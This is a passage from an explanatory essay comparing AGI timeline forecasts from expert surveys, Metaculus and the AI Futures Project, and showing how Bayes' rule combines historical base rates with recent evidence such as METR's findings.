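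| Metaculus users, general AI | July 2026 | Pass a longer Turing test and expert exams, write programs, and assemble a model car with a robot | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks, enough to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The researchers' survey is the largest but also the oldest. Its median date for AI doing all tasks moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, so the same people might well give an earlier date now. Their answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. The date by which AI would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task was 17 years away when Grace and colleagues asked for the year, but 34 years away when they named years and asked for probabilities.

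The researchers disagreed very widely, which an average of their answers doesn't show. Adamczewski calculated that a quarter of them gave less than a 1 percent chance of full automation by 2048, while another quarter gave more than a 60 percent chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives this century. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute reported that the panel's median estimate of that chance was 80 percent. Half of that is 40 percent, so the panel gave AGI very roughly a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050.

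In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts on its panel gave a 23 percent chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* points out that the institute had asked them what share of the panel would later choose that description. An expected share can differ from a probability, just as a candidate expected to get 55 percent of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of winning. The institute corrected its wording. The same critic complained that even the slowest of the survey's three scenarios involved a lot of progress, which might have pushed the answers upwards. One of the survey's designers replied that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slowest scenario.

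The AI Futures forecast is the newest and by far the most aggressive. It predicts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly meaning that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

METR's report was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. They tried several simple extrapolations, and most gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they then kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

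A model that gave such a low probability to what happened needs revising, but it is less clear how much to trust the revised version. Lifland and colleagues could not say with confidence why the old one had failed, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made mistakes. If METR's estimate is too high, the dates in their forecast are probably too early. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. By then Amodei had called for one, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported him, while Huang and US President Donald Trump had not.

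Others who took METR's report seriously changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and warned against expecting superintelligence that year. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent, according to Inc. Russia.

Some forecasts can't be compared with any of these. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. Lee points out that without a definition, nobody will be able to grade the prediction fairly. The report does grade its own predictions every year, and it counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

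### Combining history with direct evidence

We can use Bayes' rule to combine the historical record with the new measurements. We start with the odds from history and multiply them by how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI arrives by the end of 2036 than if it does not.

Davidson's method, when it counts only years, gives AGI a 2.6 percent chance by then, which is odds of 2.6 to 97.4, or about 0.027. If the evidence is ten times as likely when AGI is near as when it isn't, the odds rise to about 0.27, which is a probability of about 21 percent (0.27 divided by 1.27). For someone who starts at 10 percent, the same evidence raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 10 to 9, or about 53 percent.

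The factor of ten is only an illustration. The table shows the effect of other factors, along with Davidson's figure of 4.6 percent, which takes into account AI's limits in 2021.

| How much likelier the evidence is if AGI is near | Starting from 2.6% | Starting from 4.6% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 2.6% | 4.6% | 10% |
| 3 times | 7% | 13% | 25% |
| 10 times | 21% | 33% | 53% |
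| 30 times | 44% | 59% | 77% |
| 100 times | 73% | 83% | 92% |

The starting odds matter, but people disagree much more about how much the evidence should change them. METR found, for example, that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. Suppose the chance of seeing this would be 50 percent if AGI were near. Someone who thinks the chance would otherwise be only 10 percent should multiply the odds that AGI is near by 5. Someone who thinks companies often speed up on well-defined tasks without getting close to AGI might say 30 percent, which gives a factor of only 1.7. Dreyfus made much the same objection to AI's early successes.

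The same evidence is also easy to count several times. Suppose the results on task horizons, ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath and Anthropic's index are each twice as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. If they were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 16 and raise the probability from 2.6 percent to 30 percent. But all four measure work with clear right answers, so one improvement could have raised them together. The combined factor might then be little more than 2, which gives a probability of about 5 percent. Similarly, someone who chose a higher starting probability because computation was growing quickly can't count that growth again as new evidence.

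Some evidence should lower the estimate. If slow gains on OpenAI's real tasks are half as likely when AGI is near as when it is far off, they cut a Bayes factor of 10 to 5 and lower the estimate from 21 percent to 12 percent.

We can also work backwards from a forecast to the factor by which the evidence must have multiplied the odds. Counting only years, Davidson's method gives AGI about a 6 percent chance by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave it roughly 40 percent, which requires a factor of about 10. For the single year 2027, the method gives a chance of 1 in 370, so the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 percent requires a factor of about 200 to 700. The two factors cover different periods, and strong evidence that AGI is imminent would raise the odds for next year more than the odds for 2050. Even so, they show that the AI Futures Project considers the recent evidence much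 stronger than the panel does.

A factor in the hundreds can be reasonable. A good pregnancy test justifies a factor of 100 or more, and doctors know this because they have compared test results with whether thousands of women turned out to be pregnant. But AGI has never arrived, so nobody can check how often measurements like METR's come shortly before it.
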